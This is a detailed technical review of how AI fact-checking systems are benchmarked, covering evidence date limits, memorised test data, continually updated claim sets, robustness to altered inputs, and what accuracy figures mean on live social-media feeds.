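This is some evidence that V and colleagues' date limit worked. However, most of the dates came from page addresses and the dataset's search results. A page that a search engine dated too early could pass the original limit and also look early in the later check. The model also did about equally well on QuanTemp++ with no evidence, with earlier evidence and with all the evidence. If evidence in general didn't help it, later evidence was unlikely to help either.

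### When the date changes the verdict

Later evidence can also make a model's verdict differ from a label that was reasonable at the time. For example, Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory in April 2020, then allowed it again in May 2021, once the idea was getting serious attention. Facebook's decision didn't show that the claim was true, but by then it was harder to justify labelling it "refuted" rather than "not enough evidence".

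If a benchmark labelled the claim "refuted" in April 2020, a system that read articles from 2021 and answered "not enough evidence" would be marked wrong. If the label was instead "not enough evidence" and dated from May 2021, a system that relied on the official statements of early 2020 could be marked wrong for answering "refuted". Later evidence can lower a score as well as raise it, so an average that doesn't change may hide both effects.

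Glockner and colleagues checked 100 unflagged MultiFC claims by hand and found 40 that had supporting evidence although fact-checkers had rated them false or misleading. For 35 of them, the evidence was itself misinformation. The other five claims had become accurate after somebody made them. For example, a false report that a minister has resigned will gain genuine supporting evidence if the minister resigns a month later.

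A date limit on the evidence doesn't fully solve this problem, because the label still comes from a later investigation. The journalist who checked the claim may have interviewed experts or found documents that were not online when the claim appeared. A system limited to earlier pages might correctly conclude that there isn't enough evidence and still be marked wrong. To score it fairly, annotators would have to choose the label from the same early evidence and record the date up to which that label holds.

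## Has the model already learned the answer in training?

Restricting the evidence a language model can use doesn't remove what it already learned in training. Researchers call this problem contamination, but the word covers three situations that affect scores in different ways.

- **Memorised test item:** the training data contained the benchmark's own claim and its verdict.
- **Memorised outcome:** the training data contained reports of how the matter turned out. A model trained after 2020 has probably read that the rapper Kanye West ran for president that year, so it can confirm the claim without checking anything.
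- **General knowledge:** the claim is new, but older facts decide it or nearly do. In November 2025, a rumour said that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. Senators must be at least 30, and he was born in 2006.

Memorised test items always make a score misleading, because the model may do much worse on claims outside the benchmark. If the model has memorised how past rumours turned out, its score is a poor predictor of how it will handle today's rumours, whose outcomes nobody has reported yet. A human fact-checker would also use general knowledge, such as the age limit for senators. Such knowledge distorts a score only if researchers present the score as a measure of how well a system finds evidence, or if the task is grounded verification, where the model must judge the claim using only the given document.

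General knowledge can make a model much better at telling true claims from false ones, even about events it cannot have seen in training. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the believability of claims about events after its training data ended, on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false ones when it reported some general knowledge of the topic, but only 0.28 points higher when it reported no factual basis. The comparison relies on the model's self-reported knowledge.

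### Test claims in the tuning data

Audits of other kinds of benchmark have found many memorised test items. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit of Meta's Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a set of exam questions.

Instruction tuning can also expose a model to benchmark answers. Public instruction collections convert existing datasets into prompts and answers. P3, from October 2021, covers 62 tasks with 12 million examples, and *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes later collections that merged earlier ones. Anyone who tunes a model on such a collection trains it on every dataset inside, perhaps without noticing. Developers therefore need to search their tuning data for FEVER claims before they report a FEVER score.

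Verifiers tuned on ANLI, such as MiniCheck and ClearCheck, may have seen some of HoVer's passages in training. The passages in ANLI's first two rounds come from HotpotQA, the question set Jiang and colleagues used to make HoVer. Shared passages wouldn't reveal HoVer's labels, because ANLI's annotators wrote their own statements, but a verifier might do better on a passage it has seen before. Comparing ANLI's passages with HoVer's would show whether any appear in both.

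Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, simulated a complete overlap between training and test data. Their benchmark consists of news claims that are real, fake or ambiguous. They mixed its test claims and answers into Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, until the test claims made up 30% of the mixture, and tuned three models on it. They also made a second version of the test with invented names in both claims and evidence, so that "Trump" became "Wannetta". The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the models.

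| Model | Test claims in tuning data | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | No | 77.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 99.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 96.5 | 82.7 |

The table omits the third model, Qwen3-4B, because its published "clean" scores are identical to those of a different model elsewhere in the paper.

The contaminated models lost about 14 or 15 points when the names changed, and the clean ones lost 2 to 6. Xu and colleagues calculate a warning signal by multiplying the average loss across all their scores by the share of verdicts that changed. For Qwen3-30B, the signal was 0.08 before contamination and 5.18 after it. The 0.08 must be too low, because it is based on 1.5% of verdicts changing, and accuracy can't fall by 5.6 points unless at least 5.6% of verdicts change. But even if every verdict had changed, the clean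 model's signal would have been 4.9, still below the contaminated model's 5.18.

Replacing the names with invented ones detects contamination but doesn't remove its effect. The contaminated Llama model still scored 34 points higher than the clean one. The contaminated model may have recognised the rest of each sentence, and it may also have learned the style of OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote the claims using different instructions for each label. Tuning a model on another month's claims and testing it on these would separate the two explanations.

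### Hiding the names in a claim

Lu and Setiawan used a similar idea to look for memorised outcomes in AVeriTeC. They took the 2,554 claims on which Qwen3-14B had reached 71.0% accuracy without evidence and used a program to replace the names, places and dates it found with placeholders. The claim about Kanye West then stated only that PERSON_1, a rapper, was running for president of an unnamed country in an unspecified year. The model's probability that this claim is true fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

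| Measure | Original claims | Names hidden | Always "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Recall, supported | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall, refuted | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.634 | 0.534 | 0.500 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |

Accuracy fell by only three points because the model lost about 238 correct "supported" verdicts but gained about 158 correct "refuted" ones. Balanced accuracy is a better measure of the effect, and its margin above chance shrank by about three quarters.

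Lu and Setiawan reason that a model that verifies a claim from its content should give about the same answer when the names are masked. But nobody could verify the masked claim about the rapper, since it doesn't identify a person, a country or a year. "False" is a sensible guess, because most rappers aren't running for president. The program also garbled some claims. It labeled COVID-19 as a person, so a claim about a Russian vaccine became one about a vaccine "to fight PERSON_1".

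To measure how much of the drop comes from this loss of information, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates 97.5% of the claims. Its recall on supported claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686 when they hid the names. They conclude that most of Qwen3's drop comes from memorised outcomes.

However, GPT-2-XL is a poor control because its accuracy had little room to fall. It scored 0.606 on the original claims, lower than always answering "refuted" would, and its balanced accuracy was about 0.55. A more capable model might well respond differently to a claim it can't decide. A better control would be a model about as capable as Qwen3 whose training data predates the claims.

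Lu and Setiawan also checked whether hiding the names pushed Qwen3 towards "false" on every claim. Qwen3's probability of "true" fell by 0.28 on supported claims and by 0.09 on refuted ones, while in GPT-2-XL the two changes were almost equal. Microsoft's phi-4 showed the same pattern as Qwen3. This is evidence against a uniform push, but Qwen3 already rejected most of the refuted claims, so its probability of "true" could not fall as far on those. General knowledge about the people named would also produce this pattern.

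The experiment shows that Qwen3's correct "supported" verdicts depended heavily on names. Many of these verdicts probably came from memorised outcomes, since the claims are mostly from 2020 or earlier, but the experiment doesn't show how many. Names also help when the model can't have memorised the outcome. Xu and colleagues tested the clean Qwen3-30B on events from after its release, and it lost 5.6 points without the real names. Hiding the names in claims that postdate Qwen3-14B, the model Lu and Setiawan tested, would show how large this effect is for that model.

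They also trained a verifier on top of Qwen3 and tried to remove outcome knowledge from it. The verifier condenses Qwen3's internal representation of a claim and its early evidence into a short vector and predicts the verdict from it. To measure leakage, they tested how much the vector helped predict a summary of how events unfolded, beyond what the evidence already revealed. Shortening the vector from eight numbers to two cut this measure from 0.168 to 0.046 and lowered macro-F1 only from 0.607 to 0.577. Penalising leakage during training worked much less well.

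Lu and Setiawan say the deletion did little harm because the verdict didn't use most of the outcome information in the vector. If so, deleting that information can't have made the verdicts less dependent on memory. The measure is also imperfect because 41% of the summaries contain verdict words or negations, which partly reveal the label.

### New claims that old knowledge can settle

A simple precaution is to test a model only on claims made after its knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data ends. He et al. used a four-step procedure to test whether this works. They call a claim contaminated for a model if the model can produce from memory the evidence that professional fact-checkers used.

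1. The model receives only the claim and writes a fact-checking article about it.
2. GPT-4o-mini extracts the evidence from this article and from the professional one.
3. A program pairs the two sets of evidence with AVeriTeC's matching method and scores their similarity in three ways, once by shared words and twice by comparing vectors from small language models.
4. The program flags the claim if the word score is at least 0.25 and both vector scores are at least 0.6.

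They chose 0.6 because it agreed best with two annotators who had judged 180 claims. The two vector scores matched the annotators on 75.6% and 82.2% of the claims. It is hard to judge these figures without knowing how many claims the annotators considered contaminated. If they considered one in five contaminated, a program that never flagged anything would match them on 80%.

He and colleagues compared 491 AVeriTeC claims, none later than October 2020, with 901 English claims that fact-checkers published between October and December 2025. The average similarity between model-written and professional articles was lower on the new claims, but not by much. For GPT-5.2, one vector score fell from 0.65 to 0.54. An article on the right topic will probably resemble the professional one even if the model has no information about the event. The scores also don't test whether the model's evidence is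 true, so confidently invented evidence could raise them.

Depending on the model, the procedure flagged 17% to 29% of the new claims. He and colleagues examined four claims that it flagged for all six models. One was that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat anyone. Another was that an English town cancelled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The BBC had reported this about Scarborough in 2022. The third, which is false, was that people over 60 can get a free television licence in the UK.

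The fourth is the rumour about Barron Trump. He will be too young to run for the Senate in 2028, but that doesn't prove he never announced a run, so a careful verifier would still have to look for an announcement.

These claims are new to the benchmark but concern old facts. Fact-checkers deal with such claims regularly, as the flagged share shows. Removing them gives a better test of how well a system finds fresh evidence, but a worse estimate of how it would perform on a fact-checker's usual mix of claims.

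### Are the flagged claims simply easier?

He and colleagues then measured the effect on scores by running each model inside DEFAME, a fact-checking system that searches the web. The table gives the results in per cent for flagged and unflagged claims. Training data ends in August 2025 for GPT-5.2, January 2025 for the Gemini models and October 2023 for GPT-4o-mini. The developers of the other two models have not published a date.

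| Model | Claims flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, unflagged | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1 | 61.0 | 52.9 | 57.7 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.9 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.1 | 74.6 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3 | 57.9 | 52.9 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.3 | 74.6 | 63.7 | 57.5 | 47.2 |

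Every model did better on its flagged claims than on its unflagged ones. He et al. describe this as inflation of up to 11.3 points, the macro-F1 gap for Gemini 3.0 Flash. But the effect on the whole benchmark is smaller, because only a fraction of the claims are flagged. Weighted by the size of each group, Qwen3.5's accuracy on all 901 claims is about 66.9%, 3.2 points higher than on its unflagged claims. For the other models the difference is between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

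The flagged claims may also be easier for reasons unrelated to memory. The web has plenty of evidence about a law from 1986 but may have hardly any about a week-old video. He and colleagues tried to rule out other differences by comparing vectors for the claims, and found that flagged and unflagged claims were almost as similar to each other as claims within each group. This comparison shows that the groups have similar topics and styles, but it doesn't measure how hard the claims are to verify.

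They also found that Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, the models with the largest falls in accuracy, searched from fewer angles when a claim was flagged. They suggest that memory leads the model straight to the right evidence, but models would also search from fewer angles if the flagged claims were easy to research.

The existing results could help decide between these explanations, because the procedure flagged different claims for different models. If GPT-5.2 also did better on the claims flagged only for Qwen3.5, those claims would be easier for models in general. If only Qwen3.5 did better on them, memorization would be the more likely cause.

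The evidence that contamination changes the ranking is weak. By macro-F1, Gemini 3.0 Flash leads on flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on unflagged ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rises from last on flagged claims to second on unflagged ones. But the top three scores on unflagged claims are within 0.3 points of each other, and each model has its own set of unflagged claims. By accuracy, the order barely changes.

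For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues kept only the 154 claims that none of the three similarity scores had flagged for any model.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.4 | 39.1 |
| Always "refuted" | 68.2 | 27.0 |

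Always answering "refuted" would be more accurate than any of the models, because 105 of the 154 claims have that label. The models score much higher than that baseline on macro-F1. But only 19 claims are labeled "supported", and getting one more of them right raises recall on that label by about five points, so DeepSeek's four-point lead could easily be due to chance. The strict filter may also have selected the most obscure claims, so scores below 56% may understate how well these models handle new claims in general.

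Training data that extends into late 2025 may include the fact-checks of all 901 claims, so testing newer models as He and colleagues intended would require newer claims.

### Benchmarks that keep adding claims

VERITAS avoids this problem by adding claims every quarter. Rothermel and colleagues have released 1,000 claims for each quarter from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026 and plan to continue until at least the end of 2028. They say only the latest quarter is generally suitable for comparing models, and they use earlier quarters to study how performance changes over time.

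Without web search, every model they tested made larger errors on claims from after its knowledge cut-off. On average, the mean squared error rose from about 0.6 to over 0.8, which is not much better than always answering "not enough information". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. The models have different cut-off dates, so the rise is less likely to be due to claims becoming harder over time. The same rise appeared on claims without images or videos. Other research is less clear, with He and colleagues citing one study that found no abrupt drop after the cut-off and another that found a drop only for true claims.

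Such a drop can also fail to show up in a benchmark. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write difficult questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers published after their cut-off, and on average did about two points better. But when the models had to fill in gaps in the same papers' abstracts, they usually did worse after the cut-off, mostly by one to five points. A steady score over time therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the source material. This matters for VERITAS, where language models rewrite the claims, and for LiveFact, where they write them.

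The VERITAS results for early 2026 include some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that are newer than those He and colleagues tested. All the claims date from after the models' training cut-offs. Accuracy here means placing a claim in the correct one of three bands.

| Model | Error, no search | Error, with search | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
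| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 0.360 | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1% | 82.9% |

Search reduced the error of all five models. But even without evidence, Gemini 3 Flash put 81% of the claims in the right band, although the claims were evenly split between positive and negative. It can't have memorised outcomes that hadn't happened yet, so it must have relied on general knowledge, plausibility, or cues in the wording and images.

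The way Rothermel and colleagues balance the benchmark may give models a cue. Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks concern claims that are acceptable as they stand, so language models write corrected versions of misleading claims to make up the positive half. Rothermel and colleagues found that models had no noticeable advantage on these corrected claims, and Gemini 3 Flash made much larger errors on the positive half than on the negative half. They warn that tuning a model on the data could still teach it to recognise the corrected claims.

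LiveFact bases its claims on news events instead of fact-checks. Xu and colleagues collected 737 events from Google News in November 2025, used o4-mini to write 4,392 claims about them, and then reviewed the claims. Each event has three sets of evidence: headlines published up to three days before the event, up to the day itself, and up to three days after it. One scoring mode uses the claim's final label as the correct answer. The other uses the label that the available headlines justify, so a true claim counts as "ambiguous" until there is enough evidence for it.

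Of the 18 models in the main test, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the highest average over all modes and dates, at 72.4%, and GPT-5.2 had 71.5%. In the evidence-based mode with only the earliest headlines, 84% of the claims are "ambiguous", so always giving that answer would be more accurate than the best model, which reached 82.8%. GPT-5.2 had the best macro-F1 in this setting, at 64.2, compared with about 30 for always answering "ambiguous".

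Six of the 18 models matched the final labels more often than a model would by following the earliest headlines perfectly. Those headlines settle 694 claims, and another 1,473 remain ambiguous to the end, so such a model would match the final label on 2,167 claims, or 49%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched the most, at 55.8%, followed by Qwen3-30B at 55.2%. The events hadn't happened yet, so the models were probably guessing from how plausible the claims sounded or how o4-mini had worded them. For example, its instructions for ambiguous claims suggested stating a public figure's private motive as a fact.

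Keeping a benchmark current takes continuous work. Xu and colleagues promise monthly updates, but in August 2026 the public collection that includes the February set, *livefact 2026 02*, contained only four sets.

Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, combine new claims with a penalty for models that rely on familiar names. Their score has three parts.

- **h**, the F1 score on invented and genuine news stories that people write for the test. For their trial, Xu and Yan produced 100 of each, modelled on recent PolitiFact checks.
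- **w**, based on accuracy on claims from the social network X, which the model judges with web search. The labels follow days later, when fact-checkers have reached a verdict.
- **b**, the model's accuracy on LIAR2, an updated version of LIAR, with invented names, minus its accuracy with the real ones.

The final score is

(1 + b) × (h + w) / 2

Xu and Yan tested 17 models, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 0.788. They then tuned GPT-4o-mini on the test material and its labels. Its h rose from 0.40 to 0.52 and its w from 0.62 to 0.85, but its b fell from 0.03 to −0.18, so the final score rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. Xu and Yan take this small change as evidence that the score separates skill from memory.

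The final score is stable only if the tuning data covers all three parts. If a model had memorised only the stories and the posts from X, b would stay at 0.03 and the final score would rise to 1.03 × (0.52 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.71. If it had memorised only LIAR2, the score would fall to 0.82 × (0.40 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.42, although the model would be no worse at judging new claims. The formula therefore can't correct for memorisation of the stories or posts alone, and only the use of new claims protects against it. Xu and Yan can't release their claims because of the licences of X and PolitiFact, so anyone using the method has to collect new ones.

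## Do scores hold on other datasets, altered inputs and live claims?

Even without leaks or memorised answers, a score may apply only to one dataset, format, and mix of true and false claims. Several studies have tested verifiers under conditions different from those of their original tests, and most found that scores or rankings changed.

### The same systems on four datasets

Usmanova and colleagues tested nine systems on AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER. One guesses at random. Two word-counting classifiers and two small language models, Longformer and DistilRoBERTa, learned to predict each dataset's labels from the claims alone. Llama 3.1, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, judged the claims with and without retrieved passages. The last two systems, SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, search for evidence, and AIC CTU beat SANCTUARY in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The table gives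 macro-F1 for some of the nine systems.

| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, claim only | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with retrieved passages | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| AIC CTU | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| SANCTUARY | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |

SANCTUARY has the highest score on three datasets, although on ClimateFEVER a word counter is only 0.3 points behind. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts, it scored lower than all four classifiers that saw no evidence. AIC CTU won the AVeriTeC competition but doesn't have the highest score on any dataset in this table, and on AVeriTeC it only ties with a word counter. Its strength is finding the expected evidence. On AVeriTeC's older official score, which counts a verdict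 only if the evidence is good enough, it scored 0.54 there to SANCTUARY's 0.22. SANCTUARY scored higher by that measure on the other three datasets. AIC CTU got zero on ClimateCheck, probably because its search method didn't work on a collection of 394,000 abstracts, twelve times as many documents as in AVeriTeC.

The published ClimateCheck figures for SANCTUARY contradict each other. Its macro-F1 doesn't match its scores for the separate labels, and its official score of 0.46 is higher than its accuracy of 37.0%, which is impossible because the official score counts only correct verdicts. If the label scores are right, SANCTUARY drops 19 points from SciFact instead of 39, and ranks fifth on ClimateCheck instead of finishing below random guessing.

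Poor search explains much of the variation. Replacing the retrieved passages with the annotators' evidence raised the accuracy of the two Llama models by 14 to 22 points. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, Claude Opus 4.8 got 51 right without evidence and 55 with the annotators' evidence, but only 24 with passages from a simple keyword search and 30 when it could ask for a second search.

The score may have fallen from 51 to 24 because the prompt asked the model to switch from open to grounded verification, not because the passages misled it. The study's prompts define each verdict by what the evidence shows, so a model that receives irrelevant passages and follows the instruction should answer "not enough evidence". AVeriTeC marks that answer wrong for most claims.

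### Equal scores, different mistakes

Grounded verifiers can also differ in ways that an average score doesn't show. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five of them on the development set of LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark of model-written sentences and their source documents. The five were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models.

The two best verifiers, GPT-4 Turbo and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2 and 77.4. Godbole and Jia measured how far the two flagged the same sentences by dividing the number that both called unsupported by the number that at least one did. If each verifier flags 100 sentences and they share 60, this overlap is 60/140, or 43%. Godbole and Jia split the benchmark into 14 parts, and the overlap was below 50% on five and below 65% on nine. A developer who reads the flagged sentences to find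 out what a summariser gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the verifier.

GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck also err in opposite directions. They have the same balanced accuracy on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported sentences and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse. MiniCheck would therefore better suit a newspaper that wants to catch every invented fact, and GPT-4 Turbo a company that wants few false alarms, but the leaderboard scores don't show this difference.

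Such differences matter when researchers use a verifier to measure how often other models make things up. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points and one of the smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it by 11.2, though the two again had the same balanced accuracy. When Godbole and Jia counted a whole summary as wrong if any of its sentences was unsupported, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. GPT-4 Turbo also misjudged 26% of the comparisons between pairs of text-writing systems, and the larger MiniCheck misjudged 20%. In these cases, the verifier either found a significant difference that the human labels don't show or missed one that they do. No verifier ranked a significantly worse system above a better one.

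Part of the cause is that all five verifiers rely heavily on words shared between the sentence and the document. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported sentences that copied the most word pairs from the document. For example, a summary of the bus-lane report that says "rush-hour journey times fell by 40%" copies the report except for one number. The verifiers were also more likely to reject a supported sentence if it was worded differently from the document.

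The other cause is that some verifiers can't process a long document at once. They split it into pieces and accept a claim if any piece supports it, so a claim that combines facts from two pieces fails. Godbole and Jia made the larger MiniCheck process documents in pieces of 500 tokens. On eight of eleven datasets, over 10% of the claims whose wording drew on more than one piece changed from supported to unsupported. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

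Users can correct part of this with a few human labels. MiniCheck labels a sentence as supported if the probability it produces is above 0.5. On RAGTruth's question-answering part, its estimates of how often systems make things up were wrong by 14.4 points on average. Moving the cut-off so that the estimate matched human labels for one system reduced the average error on the others to 3.4 points. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy, the leaderboard's measure, raised the average error to 20.2 points.

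### Moving the evidence within the prompt

A verifier should give the same verdict wherever the evidence appears in its input. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested this with five open models on HoVer, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER. They placed the correct evidence at one of eleven positions, from start to end, in a text about llamas, and used four input lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The table gives two models' accuracy on FEVEROUS, where guessing gets about 0.50. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest accuracy across the four lengths.

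| Input | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Claim and evidence, no other text | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Evidence at the start | 0.69–0.75 | 0.83–0.84 |
| Evidence in the middle | 0.52–0.63 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Evidence at the end | 0.67–0.76 | 0.79–0.82 |

The models tie when given only the evidence, so a benchmark that supplies nothing else would not distinguish them. When the evidence was in the middle of a 16,384-token input, Qwen2.5 did little better than guessing and worse than it did without evidence. Llama lost up to 11 points. Qwen3 32B, a newer model, was the most stable of the five, and its average accuracy stayed above its no-evidence score at every evidence position and input length.

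The llama text makes the experiment clean but artificial, because a real search returns passages on the same subject as the claim, and these could distract a model more than the llama text does. Putting the strongest passages first or last is still an easy precaution for system builders. The result also complicates comparisons, because two systems that retrieve the same passages may get different scores only because they order them differently.

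### False statements from the user

People who ask a chatbot to check a claim often paste in the post that makes it, along with its arguments. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, measured how often models give up a correct answer when shown arguments for a wrong one. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. For the question of which US state was first, the passage argues for Virginia because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607, but the correct answer is Delaware.

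Let Q be the questions that a model answers correctly without the passage, and M the questions on which it picks the passage's wrong answer after reading it. The susceptibility rate is

MSR = |Q ∩ M| / |Q| × 100

A model that knows 300 answers and abandons 180 has a rate of 60%. Han and colleagues compared four small open models before and after instruction tuning. They presented the passage in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a message attributed to the assistant. The table shows the rates for questions that people had typed into Google.

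| Model | Same message | Separate user message | Assistant's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before tuning | 46.9 | 52.3 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, after tuning | 67.1 | 77.3 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before tuning | 44.7 | 52.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after tuning | 88.2 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| Mistral 7B, before tuning | 42.8 | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| Mistral 7B, after tuning | 54.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before tuning | 73.3 | 68.6 | 78.7 |
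| Qwen2.5 7B, after tuning | 79.2 | 84.6 | 86.0 |

Before tuning, all four models were most likely to accept a false passage when it came in the assistant's message. Tuning made them all more likely to accept one from the user, by 16 to 40 points when it came in a separate message. Of the three placements, the separate user message then became the most persuasive for three models, while Qwen2.5 still accepted false passages slightly more often from the assistant.

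The rates don't measure gullibility alone, because the models were told to choose the correct answer "based on the document". A model that picks Virginia is arguably following that instruction, and in grounded verification it would be right to follow the document. The comparison of placements still holds, because the instruction was always the same. The comparison before and after tuning is less reliable. Part of the rise may come from the tuned models following the instruction better, and the untuned models had no built-in message format, so Han and colleagues had to invent one.

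Han and colleagues also tried telling models to rely on their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On the same questions, GPT-4o's average rate fell by 69% and GPT-4o mini's by 20%. They report these as percentage points, but GPT-4o's average was only 44% before the instruction, so the figures must be relative changes. The open models, which are small and date from 2024, hardly changed, and the study doesn't show how larger open models behave.

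### Where current models stand

No single system leads the recent leaderboards. The top systems on LLM-AggreFact are practically tied, and the winning score in the 2026 AVeriTeC competition can't be compared with those from earlier years. On Rothermel and colleagues' VERITAS claims from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 with web search made the smallest errors, and Gemini 3 Flash put the most claims in the right band. Rankings also change when researchers correct labels, add solved examples to the prompt or remove claims that models can judge from memory.

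Of these results, the one on VERITAS is the best guide to performance on new claims. The two leaders each got about 90% of its claims right, but VERITAS is balanced between positive and negative claims, unlike most streams of real claims.

### What 90% accuracy means on a live feed

Suppose a platform runs a verifier on 1,000 posts, 50 of them false, and the verifier correctly classifies 90% of the false posts and 90% of the true ones. It flags 45 of the false posts and 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct. The table shows results for other mixes of true and false posts.

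| False posts among 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

In general, if π is the share of false claims, r the share of false claims that the verifier catches and s the share of true claims that it passes, the share of correct flags is

rπ / (rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

The verifier in the middle row would have to cut its wrong flags from 95 to 5, and so pass 99.5% of true posts, for nine out of ten flags to be correct without missing more false posts. Its accuracy would rise only from 90% to 99%, and a program that flagged nothing would score 95%. Improvements that look small on a benchmark can therefore matter a great deal on a feed, and a benchmark with a few hundred true claims is too small to show whether a verifier passes 99% of them or 99.5%.

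The mix of true and false posts is different when users choose which posts to check. X users can tag chatbots in replies. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to fact-check something between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People probably ask mostly about posts they doubt, which should raise the share of false ones and make flags more reliable. But *Fact-check?* (2026) notes that some users tag the bot only to mock the person who posted.

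*Fact-check?* also reports that three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of these posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The model therefore agreed with a professional about as often as another professional did, within a margin of error of several points. The disagreement also means that many posts have no label that professionals would all accept, so high accuracy on them might depend more on the choice of labels than on the verifier's ability.

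Breaking news is harder to verify because the evidence doesn't exist yet. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-generated footage of strikes and recycled images from other wars spread widely on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok performed in those weeks.

### Unanswered claims, topics and languages

A verifier can also decline to give a verdict. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages to five models without web access. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o scored 73.3% but answered only 57% of the claims, so the published accuracy must leave out unanswered claims. The last column below multiplies the two figures to estimate the share of all claims each model judged correctly, assuming that every model's accuracy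 was calculated this way.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on answered claims | Correct verdicts among all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% |

GPT-4o ranks first on answered claims and third on all claims. Saju and colleagues call its 43% refusal rate critically high, but the instruction offered "no verdict" for claims that a model couldn't settle, which is a reasonable answer from a model without web access. The refusals are useful if a journalist then checks those claims, but otherwise almost half of the claims go unchecked, and the score on all claims matters more.

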